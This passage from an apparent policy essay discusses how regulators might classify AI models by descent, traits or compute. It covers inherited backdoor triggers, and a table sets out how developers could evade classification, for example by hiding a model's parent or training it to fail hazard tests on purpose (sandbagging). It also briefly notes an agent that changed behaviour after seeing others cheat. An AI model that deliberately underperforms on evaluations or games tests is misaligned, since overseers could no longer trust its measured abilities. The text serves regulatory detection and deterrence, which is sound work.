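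Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of others. A regulator could then set a threshold on the worst result across several settings instead of on one result from an agent tested alone. The class would be larger but probably more stable. Grouping by descent would also have been stable, because gpt-4.1 belongs to the same family before and after it sees cheating, but no one could have predicted from its family what it was about to do.

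### How long a family name stays useful

Classification by descent is more stable than classification by measured traits because adjusting a prompt or fine-tuning a model can change its traits but not its ancestry. Adding a new derivative also leaves existing relationships intact, since it is placed under its parent. However, models can keep the same family label after they lose the similarities that made the label useful.

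Gnoli describes a similar problem with musical instruments. Early pianos had strings stretched over the soundboard, so classifiers put pianos with the table zithers. Later pianos hold the strings on a cast-iron frame, so by structure they belong with the frame zithers, but classifiers still put them with the table zithers. By contrast, classifiers stopped counting the crowth, a medieval instrument, as a lyre after makers added a neck.

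For an AI hazard, one can estimate how quickly a family name loses its value. As before, let s be the chance that a flaw survives from parent to child and n the chance that the child acquires it some other way. If the parent has the flaw with probability p, the child has it with probability

n + s(1 − n)p

Each generation therefore multiplies the difference between a flawed ancestor's descendants and a clean ancestor's by s(1 − n). The table uses the earlier figures, 0.4 and 0.001 for a planted trigger and 0.9 and 0.27 for weak refusals, and assumes they stay the same in every generation.

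| Flaw | Ancestor | Chance in a child | Chance after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | flawed | 40% | 1.2% |
| Trigger | clean | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Weak refusals | flawed | 93% | 81% |
| Weak refusals | clean | 27% | 69% |

After five generations, the family name is nearly useless for predicting refusals, because most descendants fail to refuse whether or not their ancestor was flawed. It still helps in the search for a trigger, since descendants of the flawed ancestor are about seven times as likely to have it. Even so, a team would have to test more than 80 of them on average to find one with the trigger. Toh and Jain warn that the gap between the model that was evaluated and the models people use widens with each generation. A regulator could let a presumption based on descent expire after a certain number of generations, with a longer limit for triggers than for refusals.

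Merging causes a different kind of instability, because it puts one model in two families. Averaging the weights of models from different bases tends to produce something that barely works, so most merged models have parents from the same base and stay within one large family. They can still belong to several of the smaller families inside it. After four rounds of merging, a model can have 16 different great-great-grandparents, and a recall of any one of them would include it.

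One remedy is to put all merges of the same two parent models in a class of their own, whoever made them. Millikan similarly counts organisms as a historical kind if they come from crosses between the same two species, even when the crosses happened on separate occasions.

### Thresholds that age

A model's compute total depends on its lineage and, like the lineage, stays fixed. But the ability that a given total indicates changes, because developers can get the same ability from less computation as training methods improve. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. That is well below the EU's threshold, so the two models would be in different classes despite being equally dangerous.

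LawAI describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, with a threshold that started at 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

Toh and Jain propose using compute as a floor. A high total would be enough to put a model in a strict tier, but a low total would not keep it out if tests showed it was dangerous. This keeps the advantage of compute, which is that companies know the total before training starts. It doesn't fix the opposite error of keeping a once-impressive model in the strict tier after far better ones have become freely available.

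### Getting out of a category

Some developers will try to leave a category without lying. LawAI gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Similarly, if a rule defined model families by weights alone, an AI company could train its own model on the parent model's answers and truthfully say that it had copied no weights.

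Other developers will lie, and how they lie will depend on the kind of rule. A descent rule gives them a reason to hide a model's parent, while a trait rule gives them a reason to make the model do badly on the tests that determine its classification, or to submit a weaker version for testing.

| Deception | Likely cost | How somebody might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the parent's name from the files | Almost nothing | Comparing the weights with those of likely parents |
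| Retraining until the weights no longer match | A substantial share of the parent's training compute | Training records, or odd answers that both models share |
| Training the model to fail on one hazard | Perhaps a few thousand examples | Brief retraining to see whether the ability returns |
| Submitting a weaker version for testing | Little, if the company already has one | Running the same tests on the product that customers use |

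The compute estimates are rough, but the differences between them are large. By the usual formula, retraining all of a model's weights on a tenth as much text as its parent used takes a tenth of the parent's compute, which for P is 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Even that may not hide the link to the parent. Teaching a model to give wrong answers to one kind of question should take far less compute, judging by how little data Dubiński and colleagues needed to teach one to count letters.

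A hidden parent may also be easier to uncover years later if somebody has kept both sets of weights, because the evidence stays in the files unless the developer took steps to erase it. Deliberate failure on a test is harder to distinguish from a real lack of ability. A tester could start by predicting the model's score from its other scores, using a method like Ruan and colleagues'. If the predicted score on a hazard test is about 70% and the model scores 15%, it deserves a closer look.

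The tester could then fine-tune the model briefly on similar questions. If the ability comes back after a few dozen examples, the developer either hid it or tried to remove it and did a poor job. For a model with public weights, the regulator hardly needs to know which, because anyone else could bring the ability back too.

Whether a developer will try any of this depends on more than the cost of the trick. If G is what the company gains by escaping the category, C the cost of the deception, F the penalty and q the chance of being caught, cheating pays when

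G > C + qF

Suppose escaping a classification is worth $5 million and the penalty is $20 million. A disguise that costs $1 million pays if the chance of detection is below 20%, and one that costs $50,000 pays if the chance is below about 25%. Cutting the cost of deception twentyfold therefore raises the detection rate the regulator needs by only about five percentage points. In this range, better detection or a larger penalty would deter evasion more than raising its cost would.

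This calculation works only for companies that a regulator can fine. An anonymous uploader who hides a model's parent may risk nothing except a deleted account, so the hosting platform would have to check the model's parentage. Toh and Jain propose that a system whose developer hasn't shown it to be safe should get the narrowest access its tier allows, or go provisionally into the next tier up. A platform could treat models with no named parent the same way. An uploader would then gain nothing by leaving the parent's name blank, and to hide the parent would have to make a specific false claim that one comparison of weights could disprove.
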